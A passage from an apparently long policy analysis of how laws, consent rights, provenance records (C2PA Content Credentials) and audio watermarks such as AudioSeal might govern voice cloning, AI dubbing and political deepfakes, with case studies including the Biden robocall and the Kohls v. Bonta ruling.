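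The bill's sponsors have tried to meet these objections. According to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, they added the counter-notice to protect free speech, along with an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents facts in a notice would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exclusions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. This strict standard should deter companies that send notices in bulk, but it helps an amateur satirist less, because they would have to find a lawyer and sue. Dropping the notary requirement and making platforms restore material after a valid counter-notice would answer much of the criticism without weakening the right itself.

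### Would everyone have to register their voice?

To check that a customer owns a voice, a company needs only the consent statement and the voice sample, and it can delete the embeddings of both after comparing them. To stop customers cloning people who have never used the service, it needs a way to recognise those people's voices. ElevenLabs has kept a list of "no-go" voices that its customers may not clone, mainly those of politicians during election campaigns. Extending that protection to everyone would mean collecting the whole population's voiceprints. A thief could use a stolen collection to pass voice identity checks, and people cannot change their voices as they would a password.

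The NO FAKES Act does not require a central database of voices. Its public directory of rights after death would contain names and contact details, its fingerprints identify files rather than voices, and it places no general duty on platforms to search for replicas. The right therefore works only after publication, when the person depicted has found the replica and complained, which is too late for a robocall on the eve of a vote. Limiting advance checks to a few public figures, with their agreement, seems a fair compromise, because forgers gain most from those voices and many recordings of them are already public. Signed identity records could let other speakers prove consent without handing their voices to a central database.

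### Whose consent does a dub need?

A dubbed film can involve two performers, the actor on screen and the actor who speaks the translated lines. If the studio clones the screen actor's voice to speak French, listeners identify the screen actor, who would hold the right under the NO FAKES Act. If the studio clones the voice of the actor who regularly dubs that performer into French, a voice French audiences often know well, the right would belong to the dubbing actor.

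In January 2025 ElevenLabs announced that it would recreate the voice of Alain Dorval, who had dubbed Sylvester Stallone into French for decades and died in 2024, for the French version of the film *Armor*. Dorval's daughter, the politician Aurore Bergé, said the family had agreed only to a test. Stallone's permission could not have settled that dispute because the voice was Dorval's, and the family's permission would not have covered changes to Stallone's mouth. A lip-synced dub with a cloned dubbing voice uses material from both performers and should have the consent of both.

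The answer is harder with a third method, in which a human dubbing actor performs the lines, supplying the timing and emotion, and software converts the sound into the screen actor's voice. The bill protects a voice that people can readily identify, and the audience recognises only the screen actor's. The dubbing actor would therefore have no claim under the bill, even though the performance is largely theirs. Their protection would have to come from a contract or union agreement that requires the studio to license the performance itself.

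A dubbing actor whom the studio replaces altogether has even less to rely on. If the star consents to a voice clone and software does the rest, the file contains nothing from the dubbing actor, so they have nothing to refuse consent to. Loss of work may be the dubbing profession's main grievance, but a right over one's own voice does not cover it.

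## Punish deception and leave the tools alone

A deception rule depends on how somebody uses a recording, whereas rules about origin, purpose and consent depend on the recording itself or the person it depicts. People could clone, dub or animate whatever they liked without a notice, and the law would apply only when somebody used the result to steal, fake an endorsement or keep voters at home.

Much of that law is older than the software. In the 1980s the singer Bette Midler refused to perform in a Ford advert, so Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A US appeals court held in 1988 that deliberately imitating a widely known singer's voice to sell a product wrongs the singer. The same reasoning covers a voice clone. *Is This Real?* (2026), by the Washington law firm Wiley, notes that AI impersonation can often violate this right, called the right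 of publicity. The right mainly protects people against commercial use of their identity, so it does little for someone whose voice a stranger clones for other purposes. States are also adding newer laws.

### Why supporters want no special rule for synthetic speech

Under a deception rule, lawful users don't have to prove that their use is allowed. Wexton needs no exemption, because she deceives nobody. A dubbing studio doesn't have to work out whether lip-sync re-rendering is "solely" translation. If a Hindi dub drops the "not" from a nutritionist's warning, the nutritionist has made a mistake but has not committed fraud, because they didn't know about the error. The rule also covers deception that involves no synthetic speech, such as putting a false date on a genuine recording, which a labelling rule for synthetic speech does not cover.

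A label can also fail to prevent deception. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *AI-Generated Advertising* (2026) describes a hypothetical advert that looks like an ordinary TikTok clip, in which someone in a car talks about their experience with a product. Small print discloses that the performer is AI-generated. Viewers may read it and still believe that a real customer had the experience. A rule against deception would address that belief directly.

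Supporters also object that, to catch the few who lie, a labelling rule makes everyone else, including satirists whose work depends on delivery, add words the state has chosen. American judges have taken this objection seriously.

### Falsity, state of mind and harm

To win a traditional fraud case, a claimant has to show that the defendant made a false statement about something important, knew it was false or did not care, and meant the claimant to rely on it. The claimant must also have relied on it and lost something as a result. Newer laws often drop or soften one of these requirements. Each change makes cases easier to win and exposes more otherwise lawful speech to liability.

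Falsity can be hard to define, as an advert described by PolitiFact (2026) shows. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee published a video in which an AI-generated James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, read out posts from X. Talarico had written the posts but had never recorded himself reading them. The advert is accurate if falsity concerns what a candidate believes, but false if it concerns what happened. Article 50 avoids this choice by treating a false appearance of authenticity as enough, whatever the publisher intended, but a legislator who wants to punish deception has to decide which kind of falsity counts.

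A law against deception may require a purpose to deceive, knowledge, or only recklessness, which means ignoring an obvious risk. Some civil rules require none of these. A law may also require an actual loss or only a likely one, and the loss may be of money, reputation or a vote.

| Case | Is anything false? | Intent or knowledge | Harm | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dubbed creator | Not in a faithful dub | None | None | Lawful |
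| The restored voice | No | None | None | Lawful |
| The executive avatar | No, if the figures are right | None | None | Lawful |
| The Biden robocall | Yes, who was speaking | Strong evidence | To voters and to Biden, though hard to measure | Unlawful on paper |
| The Adams calls | The implied command of Mandarin | Unclear | Hardly any | Lawful |
| The licensed avatar in propaganda | Yes, that a real person holds these views | Probable | To the model's reputation and to public debate | Depends on the statute |

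The approach works well for the first three rows because nobody has to fill in a form or add a notice. If Klarna's avatar had announced invented revenue, securities law would have applied just as if the chief executive had announced it in person. The Adams calls go unpunished because a prosecutor would have to show that the mayor wanted residents to think he spoke their languages, and that someone was worse off for believing it.

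The propaganda videos are a harder case. Their maker surely wanted viewers to believe they were watching a sincere supporter, but no viewer lost money, and whether the model was harmed depends on whether anyone recognised them. A fraud claim would probably fail, but a statute that protects reputation might work if investigators could identify the customer.

### The FTC's impersonation rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, completed a rule in February 2024 that forbids posing as a government body or a business, or falsely claiming a connection with one, in a way that matters to consumers. According to The Record's *FTC wants to crack down on AI impersonation of individuals*, the rule lets the agency sue directly in federal court to recover what scammers have taken. The agency needed this because the Supreme Court removed its usual method of obtaining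 refunds in 2021. The FTC does not have to prove intent to get money back for victims, but civil penalties require at least implied knowledge.

A caller who falsely claims to be from a bank breaks this rule whether the voice is real or synthetic. The rule doesn't cover a caller who clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money, because the grandson is neither a business nor a government body. On the day it finished the rule, the FTC therefore proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals. The agency cited public comments about the harm from such calls, and its chair, Lina Khan, warned that fraudsters could now impersonate people "with eerie precision".

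The proposal also departed from the principle of leaving tools alone, because it would have made companies liable for supplying goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, the buyer would use for impersonation. A general dubbing service would have faced little risk. A cloning service that only asked customers to tick a box, then ignored complaints about one of them, might have had reason to know. This is a sensible middle position, because it keeps the software lawful but holds sellers liable if they wilfully ignore signs of impersonation.

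The FTC's December 2024 notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, arranged an informal hearing, which took place on 17 January 2025, three days before a new president took office. The campaign group TINA.org gave an oral statement, and its *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments* shows how far some supporters wanted the rule to go. The group's examples included celebrity scams and fake dating profiles, but also "virtual influencers", invented characters who advertise products online.

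TINA.org's timeline of the proceeding ends with that hearing, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final rule on individuals. PolicyRisk's *FTC Eyes 'Knowingly' Clause to Crack Down on Impersonation Scams*, an undated entry in a digest of federal notices, suggests that the agency has considered a knowledge requirement. If "knowingly" replaced "reason to know", a vendor that avoids learning about its customers would be harder to hold liable. Cloning a relative's voice to obtain money is already a crime, so an extended rule would mainly help the FTC get refunds more quickly. It would not have covered the Biden robocall, because the call sold nothing.

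### Italy's offence of harmful deepfakes

Italy's AI law of September 2025, in force since 10 October that year, made spreading harmful deepfakes a specific crime. The offence covers handing over, publishing or otherwise spreading images, video or voices falsified or altered with AI. It applies only if the person depicted did not consent, the material could mislead people about whether it is genuine, and spreading it causes *danno ingiusto*, or unjust harm. The penalty is one to five years in prison.

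Each condition exempts something that a simpler rule would catch. Consent protects the executive avatar and the dubbed creator. The requirement that a clip be able to mislead excludes crude parody and probably clips with a clear notice, so a label serves as a defence even though the rule does not require one. A prosecutor does not have to show that anybody was fooled. The harm condition excludes Kirkpatrick's harmless private deepfake, and merely making a file is not an offence.

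Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, but they can act without one in some cases, including when the victim is a public authority targeted because of its functions. If the Biden robocall had happened in Italy, it would appear to meet all three conditions. The same law raised the penalty for using deception to interfere with a citizen's political rights to two to six years in prison when the deception relies on AI. A prosecutor could therefore treat the voters as victims too, which a likeness right does not allow.

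A case over the propaganda videos would again depend on consent, because an Italian court would have to decide whether the models' agreement covered praise for a military government. The models would have a better argument about harm under Italian law than under a fraud statute, because Italian law doesn't require them to have lost money.

### American election laws and the courts

No US federal law specifically regulates AI-made political adverts, but Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) counts more than 30 states with laws that apply to them. Most of these states require a disclaimer. Others, including Texas and Maryland, prohibit realistic impersonation that is meant to deceive voters, and states such as Virginia let the person depicted sue over an unauthorised likeness. The candidate can go to court in most of these states, but in Maryland only the state can. Penalties range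 from small fines to prison.

California went further in September 2024 with AB 2839. The law prohibited election material that falsely showed a candidate saying or doing something, if it would look authentic to a reasonable person and was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. Anyone who received the material could sue. Satire was lawful only with a notice that it had been manipulated.

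Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", sued the day the governor signed the law. That July he had published a mock campaign advert that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to make her call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". The video carried a parody label, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California permanently barred the state from enforcing the law against Kohls and the other plaintiffs (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2025).

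Mendez accepted that protecting elections is a compelling aim, and cited the Biden robocall as an example of the danger. But the law treated speech differently according to its topic, viewpoint and speaker. It banned fakes that damaged a candidate but allowed equally false ones that flattered the candidate. Such laws survive only if the state uses the least restrictive means available.

California argued that AB 2839 only punished fraud and defamation under another name. Mendez disagreed because fraud requires reliance or an actual injury, and AB 2839 required neither. It also let almost anyone sue, while defamation law gives that right to the injured person. Mendez said narrower laws might survive, such as ones that punish false speech that actually interferes with voting or intimidates voters, target demonstrably false claims about the time, place or manner of voting, or let only harmed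 candidates sue.

California argued as a fallback that satirists could add the notice. Mendez held that compelled disclosure in political speech must meet the same demanding test, and that the prescribed text would often have filled the whole screen. A mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke", a phrase that critics of labelling now like to quote. The law was also too vague, because the state's own lawyer could not say whether it covered the Harris video.

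Part of Mendez's reasoning is weak for synthetic speech. Mendez thought California had not ruled out counter-speech, and cited evidence about the chatbot Grok and Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on X, but neither can attach a correction to a telephone call. The rest of the ruling supports a deception rule fairly well, because it directs legislators towards actual harm. It also suggests that an American version of Article 50 would be hard to defend in court where it applied to political speech.

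Mendez had ruled earlier that month against AB 2655, a companion law that would have made platforms remove reported deepfakes of candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). California appealed on 19 September 2025. In a March 2026 brief, the challengers defended the decision on the platform law, and their lawyers report no ruling from the appeals court.

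Hawaii lost next. Its Act 191 covered anyone who "recklessly" distributed deceptive adverts that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). Judge Shanlyn Park ruled against it in January 2026, finding that it "discriminates based on content and speaker" (The Washington Times, 2026). The free-speech scholar Clay Calvert welcomed the ruling as a victory for satire over a far too broad response (Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*). Recklessness about a risk is very different from deliberate deception, so the judgment doesn't settle whether a narrower statute would survive.

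Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes remains enforceable for now, though no appeals court has endorsed it. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Mary Franson, a state legislator, waited 16 months before asking for an injunction, and the judges held that this delay undercut the claim of urgency. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*, the trial judge threw out an expert declaration supporting the law because it contained citations that AI had fabricated.

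### What happened to the man behind the Biden robocall

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, organised the calls and paid a magician about $150 to produce the recording. The calls went out on 21 January 2024, two days before the primary. The cloned voice told listeners, "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." Kramer admitted responsibility after the magician spoke to a television network, so prosecutors started with unusually good evidence.

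In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying caller ID. The calls displayed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, and federal law forbids callers to falsify their number to defraud or cause harm. The FCC could not easily have based the fine on its ruling on artificial voices, which came after the calls. If Kramer refused to pay, the government would have to sue to collect.

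Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls onto the network, settled more quickly. In August 2024 it agreed to pay $1 million and follow a strict compliance plan that required it to check its customers properly. Carriers attach a signed statement to calls indicating how sure they are that the customer may use the number displayed, and Lingo had given these calls the highest rating.

New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all counts. Kramer testified that he meant the calls as a warning about AI. The defence argued that the primary was only a straw poll, because the national party had not approved its date, and that Biden was not a candidate in it, because he was not on the ballot. Jurors gave no reasons, so nobody can say which argument succeeded.

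The synthetic voice was hardly in dispute. The FCC had to establish, on a civil standard of proof, that Kramer had displayed someone else's phone number and meant harm by it. The prosecutors had to prove his purpose to a jury beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence could dispute what sort of election it was.

One case is weak evidence about deterrence, but this one isn't encouraging. Kramer boasted that about $500 had bought millions of dollars' worth of attention, and someone who wants publicity may not mind being prosecuted. The settlement with Lingo probably matters more for future calls, because a carrier has a business to protect and can refuse a suspicious customer before any calls go out.

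### The voter hears nothing at the time

The FCC's fine came eight months after the primary. In Oregon, the Secretary of State's office is investigating videos that Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican, posted during an unsuccessful run for Congress. OPB (2026) reported on the inquiry in July, after voters had chosen another candidate. Fraud victims have a chance of getting their money back, but while courts can punish a forged call, they can't rerun a primary for people who stayed at home.

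Intent requirements cause problems well before trial because they limit which ads must carry a disclosure. Many state laws apply only when the publisher means to injure a candidate, and only in the last 60 or 90 days before the vote, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Its example is Spencer Pratt, a reality television star who published unlabelled AI videos to promote his campaign for mayor of Los Angeles. California law required no disclosure if Pratt did not intend to harm an opponent or deceive voters, according to the newsletter.

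A deception rule also doesn't tell audiences when speech is synthetic. Residents who answered the Adams calls would have learned nothing from it, because the calls were lawful. Most election adverts that use AI do not disclose it. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), a count published on 4 September by a university group that tracks political advertising, found at least 164 adverts made with or enhanced by AI in the current election cycle. The 69 per cent that carried no AI disclaimer accounted for 78 per cent of the nearly $80 million spent. By mid-October the group had found more than 220 such adverts, most of them without disclosure (Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026)).

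These figures count any advert "generated or enhanced" with AI, including one that uses a synthetic background instead of stock footage, so they do not measure deception. Deepfakes, which the project defines as video of someone doing or saying something they did not do, are only part of the total. In May, when Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reported about $20 million in spending, the researchers were looking mainly for deepfakes. The September search also included other AI visuals, so some of the growth may come from the wider search.

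The true share of adverts without a disclaimer is probably higher than 69 per cent. The researchers found some adverts by searching for disclaimers, which over-represents labelled ones, and they acknowledge that other adverts use AI in ways nobody can spot. But many of the adverts without disclaimers broke no law. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026), two of the project's directors, blame a patchwork of state rules.

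Supporters of a deception rule reply that people who mean to deceive would ignore labelling rules. This is surely true of Kramer, who disguised his calls with someone else's telephone number. It is less convincing for the adverts in the Wesleyan count, because most of their sponsors are campaigns and political groups that put their names on them. These sponsors have reputations to protect and lawyers to advise them, and many might comply with a clear labelling duty if it were enforced.

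New York has such a duty, but it did not prevent a 43-second advert for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor. In the advert, AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani stroll through a park and make themselves look bad (Goldin, 2026, *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*). Small text identifies who paid, but there is no mention of AI. The state's Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August. The party has to show that the advert used AI and carried no notice, which anyone can check by watching it, but does not have to prove what Blakeman intended.

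## Record how a file was made and let others judge

The complaint about the Blakeman advert began when people noticed that the figures in the park were synthetic. Under a provenance rule, software that records, generates or edits a file would attach a signed account of what it did, so nobody would have to notice this unaided. Platforms, courts and audiences would draw their own conclusions, without anyone having to decide in advance whether the file was a deep fake, a translation or a fraud.

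The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard for records of how a file was made, which it calls Content Credentials. The coalition reports more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates in *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026).

### The case for a record on every file

If every file carried a record of how it was made, whether a phone captured it or a model generated it, having a record would not suggest wrongdoing, because a council meeting filmed on a phone would have one too. This would meet the main objection of dubbing studios and small advertisers, who dislike having to call honest work a deep fake. A Content Credential shows whether anyone has tampered with the record and whether a recognised company signed it. C2PA states in its introduction to the standard that the system makes no value judgement about the content.

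A record also holds more detail than an "AI" label. It can show that a camera filmed an interview and that software replaced the voice track but left the picture unchanged. A broadcaster might refuse such a file, a court might ask for the original, and a viewer might not mind.

Provenance records give honest speakers evidence that a genuine recording is genuine, which labels on synthetic speech cannot do. In one of C2PA's examples, a human rights worker films police violence with a device that signs its recordings. An organisation checks that the footage contains no AI-generated material, removes the worker's details and offers the footage to a court.

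An American court might still object to a compulsory record as compelled speech. But satirists would have a weaker objection than Christopher Kohls did, because metadata would not fill the screen or spoil a joke.

Neither of the idea's best-known supporters insists on a record for every file. C2PA's standard is voluntary. WITNESS, the human rights group that criticised India's verification rule, has worked with C2PA on possible harms. It accepts that the law may require records on AI output, but wants records on genuine recordings to remain each person's choice.

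### What a manifest contains

A Content Credential is technically called a manifest. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide for developers, describes its three parts, which software creates in order.

The software first writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as when a camera captured it or which program edited it. One assertion must tie the manifest to the file with a hash, a short code that the software calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one byte changes the code.

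Next the software writes the claim, which lists the assertions and includes a hash of each. One of the assertions contains a hash of the file itself. The software then signs the claim with a private key that only the signer holds. It usually embeds the manifest in the file, but can also store it separately.

To check a file, a program recalculates the hashes and tests the signature against the signer's public key. If someone has changed the audio or an assertion, the corresponding hash no longer matches. A forger could write a new manifest, but would have to sign it with a different key.

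The program then checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted companies, because a valid signature shows who issued the record, but the signer may have been careless or dishonest. For example, Lingo Telecom's signature on the Biden robocall was valid, but the rating it signed was wrong.

Records can also have gaps. If somebody crops a video with a program that does not support the standard, the record will not include the crop. According to C2PA (2025), the next company to sign the file takes responsibility for its state at that point, so people can still rely on that signer.

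### Words for dubbing and for AI

The standard calls changes "actions", and the list in version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* technical specification includes two that suit a dub. The action "c2pa.dubbed" means that somebody changed the audio, usually one or more tracks of a larger file. "c2pa.translated" means that somebody changed the language, and it carries codes for the original and new languages. Subtitling a video would be a translation without a dub.

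Neither action shows that AI was involved, since a studio that hired a human dubbing actor would record the same two actions. A separate field, the digital source type, records whether AI was used. The definitions below follow the guide and Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.79.5*, the documentation for a 2026 software development kit.

| Source type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| digitalCapture | A device recorded real life | The original interview |
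| humanEdits | People changed it with non-generative tools | A trimmed interview |
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A trained model made it | A new voice track |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Generative AI altered or enhanced existing material | A real face with a re-rendered mouth |
| compositeSynthetic | A mixture with at least one AI-generated element | Real footage with a synthetic voice |

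These codes would not distinguish a voice clone from a stock voice, although consent laws depend on that difference. The last two codes also overlap, because a lip-synced dub fits either description. Two companies could code the same video differently, and a platform that searched for only one code would miss some dubs.

Developers can mark the part of a file that AI changed. The guide's example is a face that software replaced between 32.5 and 47 seconds. Developers can also list the inputs to a model. If a dubbing company listed the voice sample it used, anyone reading the record could work out that the new voice was a clone.

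The programming kit supports the two language codes for translations, but its list of ready-made action names omits "dubbed" and "translated". Developers can type the names in themselves, so the obstacle is small, but it suggests that dubbing was not the first use the kit's makers had in mind.

Deepdub's *Content Credentials (C2PA)* describes how the dubbing company attaches signed records to its finished dubs. The records classify the dubs as "partially_ai_modified" and list the affected parts, such as audio and voice. Deepdub created this classification, so other companies' software may not recognise it. Deepdub is also not yet on the public trust list, so outside checking tools read its records correctly but report an untrusted signer. If signing fails, the customer receives the dub without a record.

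Deepdub adds no record to speech that customers generate directly from text through its programming interface, because it streams that audio in formats that cannot hold a manifest. A person with a restored voice and a robocaller would probably both use this kind of service. The C2PA standard has begun to cover streaming, and version 2.3 added live video.

### The dubbed creator's record

Suppose the dubbed creator films a video in English on a phone that signs its recordings, and a platform publishes a lip-synced Spanish version. A complete history would contain three linked records, simplified here.

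```
RECORD 1: the original video
  Signed by:  the phone's camera app
  Action:     c2pa.created, source type digitalCapture
  File hash:  code calculated from the original video

RECORD 2: the Spanish version
  Signed by:  the dubbing service
  Made from:  the original video, with Record 1 attached
  Input:      a sample of the creator's voice
  Action 1:   c2pa.opened, the original video
  Action 2:   c2pa.translated, from "en" to "es"
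  Action 3:   c2pa.dubbed, voice track,
              source type trainedAlgorithmicMedia
  Action 4:   c2pa.edited, area around the mouth,
              source type compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia
  File hash:  code calculated from the Spanish video
  Optional:   the creator's signed approval

RECORD 3: the copy that viewers receive
  Signed by:  the platform
  Made from:  the Spanish version, with Record 2 attached
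  Action 1:   c2pa.opened, the Spanish version
  Action 2:   c2pa.transcoded
  Action 3:   c2pa.published
  File hash:  code calculated from the platform's copy
```

The third record is necessary because platforms compress the videos they receive, which changes the bytes so that they no longer match the hash in the second record. The platform would list only technical actions in the third record, declaring that it had not changed the content. If the platform doesn't add this record, viewers receive a file with no valid record, however careful the dubbing service was.

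### Adding a person's signature

By design, companies and their software sign everything in the record above except the optional approval. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* explains that, since version 2.0, the core standard has focused on identifying the application, service or device that produced a file. The standard distinguishes "created" assertions, which the signer makes, from "gathered" ones, which come from other sources and which the signer does not vouch for.

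For identifying people and organisations, C2PA recommends specifications from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group. The group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) lets someone who holds a digital credential prove control of it and state their role in making the file. The group's drafts show that the credential holder's signature is added to the software company's. The holder also lists the assertions that their signature covers.

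The standard could support a consent rule because it lets anyone define new assertions. A dubbing service could add one stating that the speaker permits a Spanish version in a clone of their voice, and the speaker would then sign it. The manifest contains the hash of one file, so nobody could move the permission to a different video. The models in the propaganda videos could have signed each finished script in this way, and a video without their signature would have lacked their approval.

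The signature is only as trustworthy as the credential behind it. A news organisation can use the kind of certificate that websites use to prove their identity, according to Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions*. Alternatively, an issuer can confirm and sign facts about a person's identity. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that anyone can create some kinds of issuer, so the initiative's software trusts only issuers that the user has put on an approved list.

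Even a sound credential would show only that a particular account holder approved the file, not whose voice is in the recording. A forger with a genuine credential in their own name could approve a clone of someone else's voice, and viewers would have to notice that the name on the credential did not match the supposed speaker's.

### What a complete record would settle

A full record is most useful for answering the first of the three questions about synthetic speech, because it can show which parts of a file a model made. It can be used to answer the second only if the person depicted has signed something. The third depends on what the audience believes, which no software can record when it makes the file.

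| Case | What a record could show | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The dubbed creator | Real footage with a synthetic voice and mouth | Whether the translation is accurate |
| The restored voice | That software produced the voice | Whether the patient chose the words, without a signature |
| The executive avatar | A synthetic video that the company signed | Whether viewers of a clip would know |
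| The Biden robocall | Nothing to the person who answered | Who was speaking |
| The Adams calls | Nothing to the person who answered | Whether the mayor spoke the language |
| The licensed avatar in propaganda | A synthetic presenter, and the vendor that made it | Who wrote the script, and whether the model agreed |

Provenance records don't help in the two telephone cases because a person who answers a call receives sound and no file. Even if the city had kept perfect records of the Adams calls for a journalist to inspect later, residents would have learned nothing from them during the calls. Any machine-readable mark on a call has to be in the sound itself.

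### How a watermark works

AudioSeal, an audio watermark with public code, adds a signal that listeners should not be able to hear. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024) introduced it to mark speech from cloning systems.

AudioSeal uses two neural networks, a generator and a detector. The generator takes a finished recording *s* and produces a very quiet waveform *δ*. The marked recording is the sum *s* + *δ*. The detector learns to recognise recordings that contain such a signal.

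The developers train both networks together. They penalise the generator for audible changes, using a model of auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one close to it in time and pitch. The generator therefore learns to hide the mark under louder parts of the speech. During training, the developers also compress, filter and add noise to the marked recordings so that the networks learn a mark that survives these changes.

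AudioSeal's detector locates the watermark in time by giving every audio sample a score between 0 and 1, with 16,000 samples per second at its native rate. If a forger inserts one watermarked sentence into a genuine interview, the high scores should cover only that sentence. The watermark can also carry a short message, such as a code for the model that produced the speech.

Someone then has to turn thousands of scores into one decision. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, used the share of samples that scored above 0.5:

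*S* = (number of samples scoring above 0.5) / (total number of samples)

The tester measures *S* on many unmarked recordings and chooses a threshold that only a fixed share of them exceed. That share is the false-positive rate, which Juvela set at 1 per cent. At that rate, a platform that checked a million unmarked recordings a day would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. It would need a far stricter threshold, and would then miss more of the marked recordings that had lost quality.

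Averaging over a whole recording also weakens AudioSeal's main advantage. Ten marked seconds in an hour-long interview are less than 0.3 per cent of the samples and might not reach the threshold. An operator who wants to catch them has to test short stretches separately, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### What finding a watermark proves

A detected watermark is good evidence that someone ran the sound through a particular marking tool. It is weaker evidence that the speech is synthetic, because AudioSeal works on finished recordings and its code is public. A politician's opponents could add the mark to a genuine speech and cite it as proof of forgery. A watermark is harder to misuse this way if the company keeps its marking software private, and a signed record from the original recorder would help the politician reply. The mark does not show whether the speaker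 consented or whether anyone was misled, so the clones of Wexton's and Biden's voices could carry the same one.

The absence of a watermark proves very little. The speech may be genuine, the tool that made it may not add a mark, ordinary processing may have erased the mark, or the detector may only recognize a different company's mark. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), a Washington Post test of platforms in October 2025, noted that OpenAI and Google did not make detectors for their hidden marks available to the public. The EU's marking duty now requires providers to make such detectors available.

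A watermark can also help recover a lost manifest. The company stores a copy of the manifest online and puts its reference number in the watermark. If the metadata disappears, a program reads the number and looks up the copy, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes. A viewer who finds a dub on a messaging app with its metadata stripped could use this to trace it back to the original recording. But this works only if the watermark survives and the company maintains its database.

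### Do watermarks survive ordinary use?

Older forms of compression do little harm to the watermark. Juvela marked 1,000 speech clips of up to ten seconds and processed them in various ways. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, AudioSeal's detector found every marked clip after MP3, Ogg Vorbis and Opus compression, 99.9 per cent after added noise, and 81.7 per cent after room echo.

AudioSeal also passed a test that removed all sound above 4 kHz, roughly the upper limit of traditional telephone calls, so a mark in a robocall could plausibly reach the person who answered. However, the test did not include the compression that mobile networks use, and the listener would need a phone or carrier that checked for marks.

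Neural codecs damage watermarks much more. They use a pair of networks, one to reduce audio to a short series of codes and the other to generate the sound again from them. The regenerated speech sounds nearly the same, but the codec need not reproduce a signal that listeners cannot hear. In Juvela's test, the detector found 62.7 per cent of AudioSeal's marks after an older neural codec at a low bitrate. After four newer codecs it found between 0.9 and 2.2 per cent, about what false alarms alone would produce.

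Two other studies had similar results. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports detecting AudioSeal's mark in every clip after MP3 and AAC compression, in none after one neural codec, and in 55 to 91 per cent after another, depending on the setting. Juvela recorded 100 per cent with a version of that second codec, so results depend heavily on the settings and the threshold. *NeuMark* (2026) also reports that watermarks of AudioSeal's type survive ordinary processing well but degrade severely after neural codecs. All three papers present new watermarks that compete with AudioSeal, so their researchers benefit from showing its weaknesses, but this is unlikely to explain such large and consistent drops.

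These results matter even if nobody is trying to remove a watermark. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) notes that companies now use neural codecs widely, to compress audio and inside speech generators. An honest creator's dub could therefore lose its watermark if a friend sent it through an app that uses a neural codec. AI dubbing also generates new speech, so a watermark in the original English voice would probably not carry over to the Spanish dub, and the dubbing service would have to add its own.

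Juvela improved detection by training a new watermark on two of the newer codecs. After speech passed through any one of the neural codecs tested, the detector found between 62.6 and 98 per cent of the marks, depending on the codec. In listening tests, people rated the marked speech about as highly as the originals. However, the new mark did worse than AudioSeal after heavy MP3 compression (87.2 per cent) and much worse after room echo (25.4 per cent). Each new kind of codec may require more training, so a watermark from 2026 could become unreadable as audio software changes.

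### Do platforms keep and show the marks?

A simpler weakness of metadata is that platforms can discard it. In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. None of them kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube showed a notice, "Altered or synthetic content", and viewers had to open the description to see it.

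Google and Meta, which own several of the platforms in the test, sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind the standard. Google said adoption would take time. The newspaper also found that the version of Sora for software developers added no Content Credentials, so the same model could produce files with or without a record.

One video on default settings cannot show how often platforms fail, but that month Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, reported a larger test. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third.

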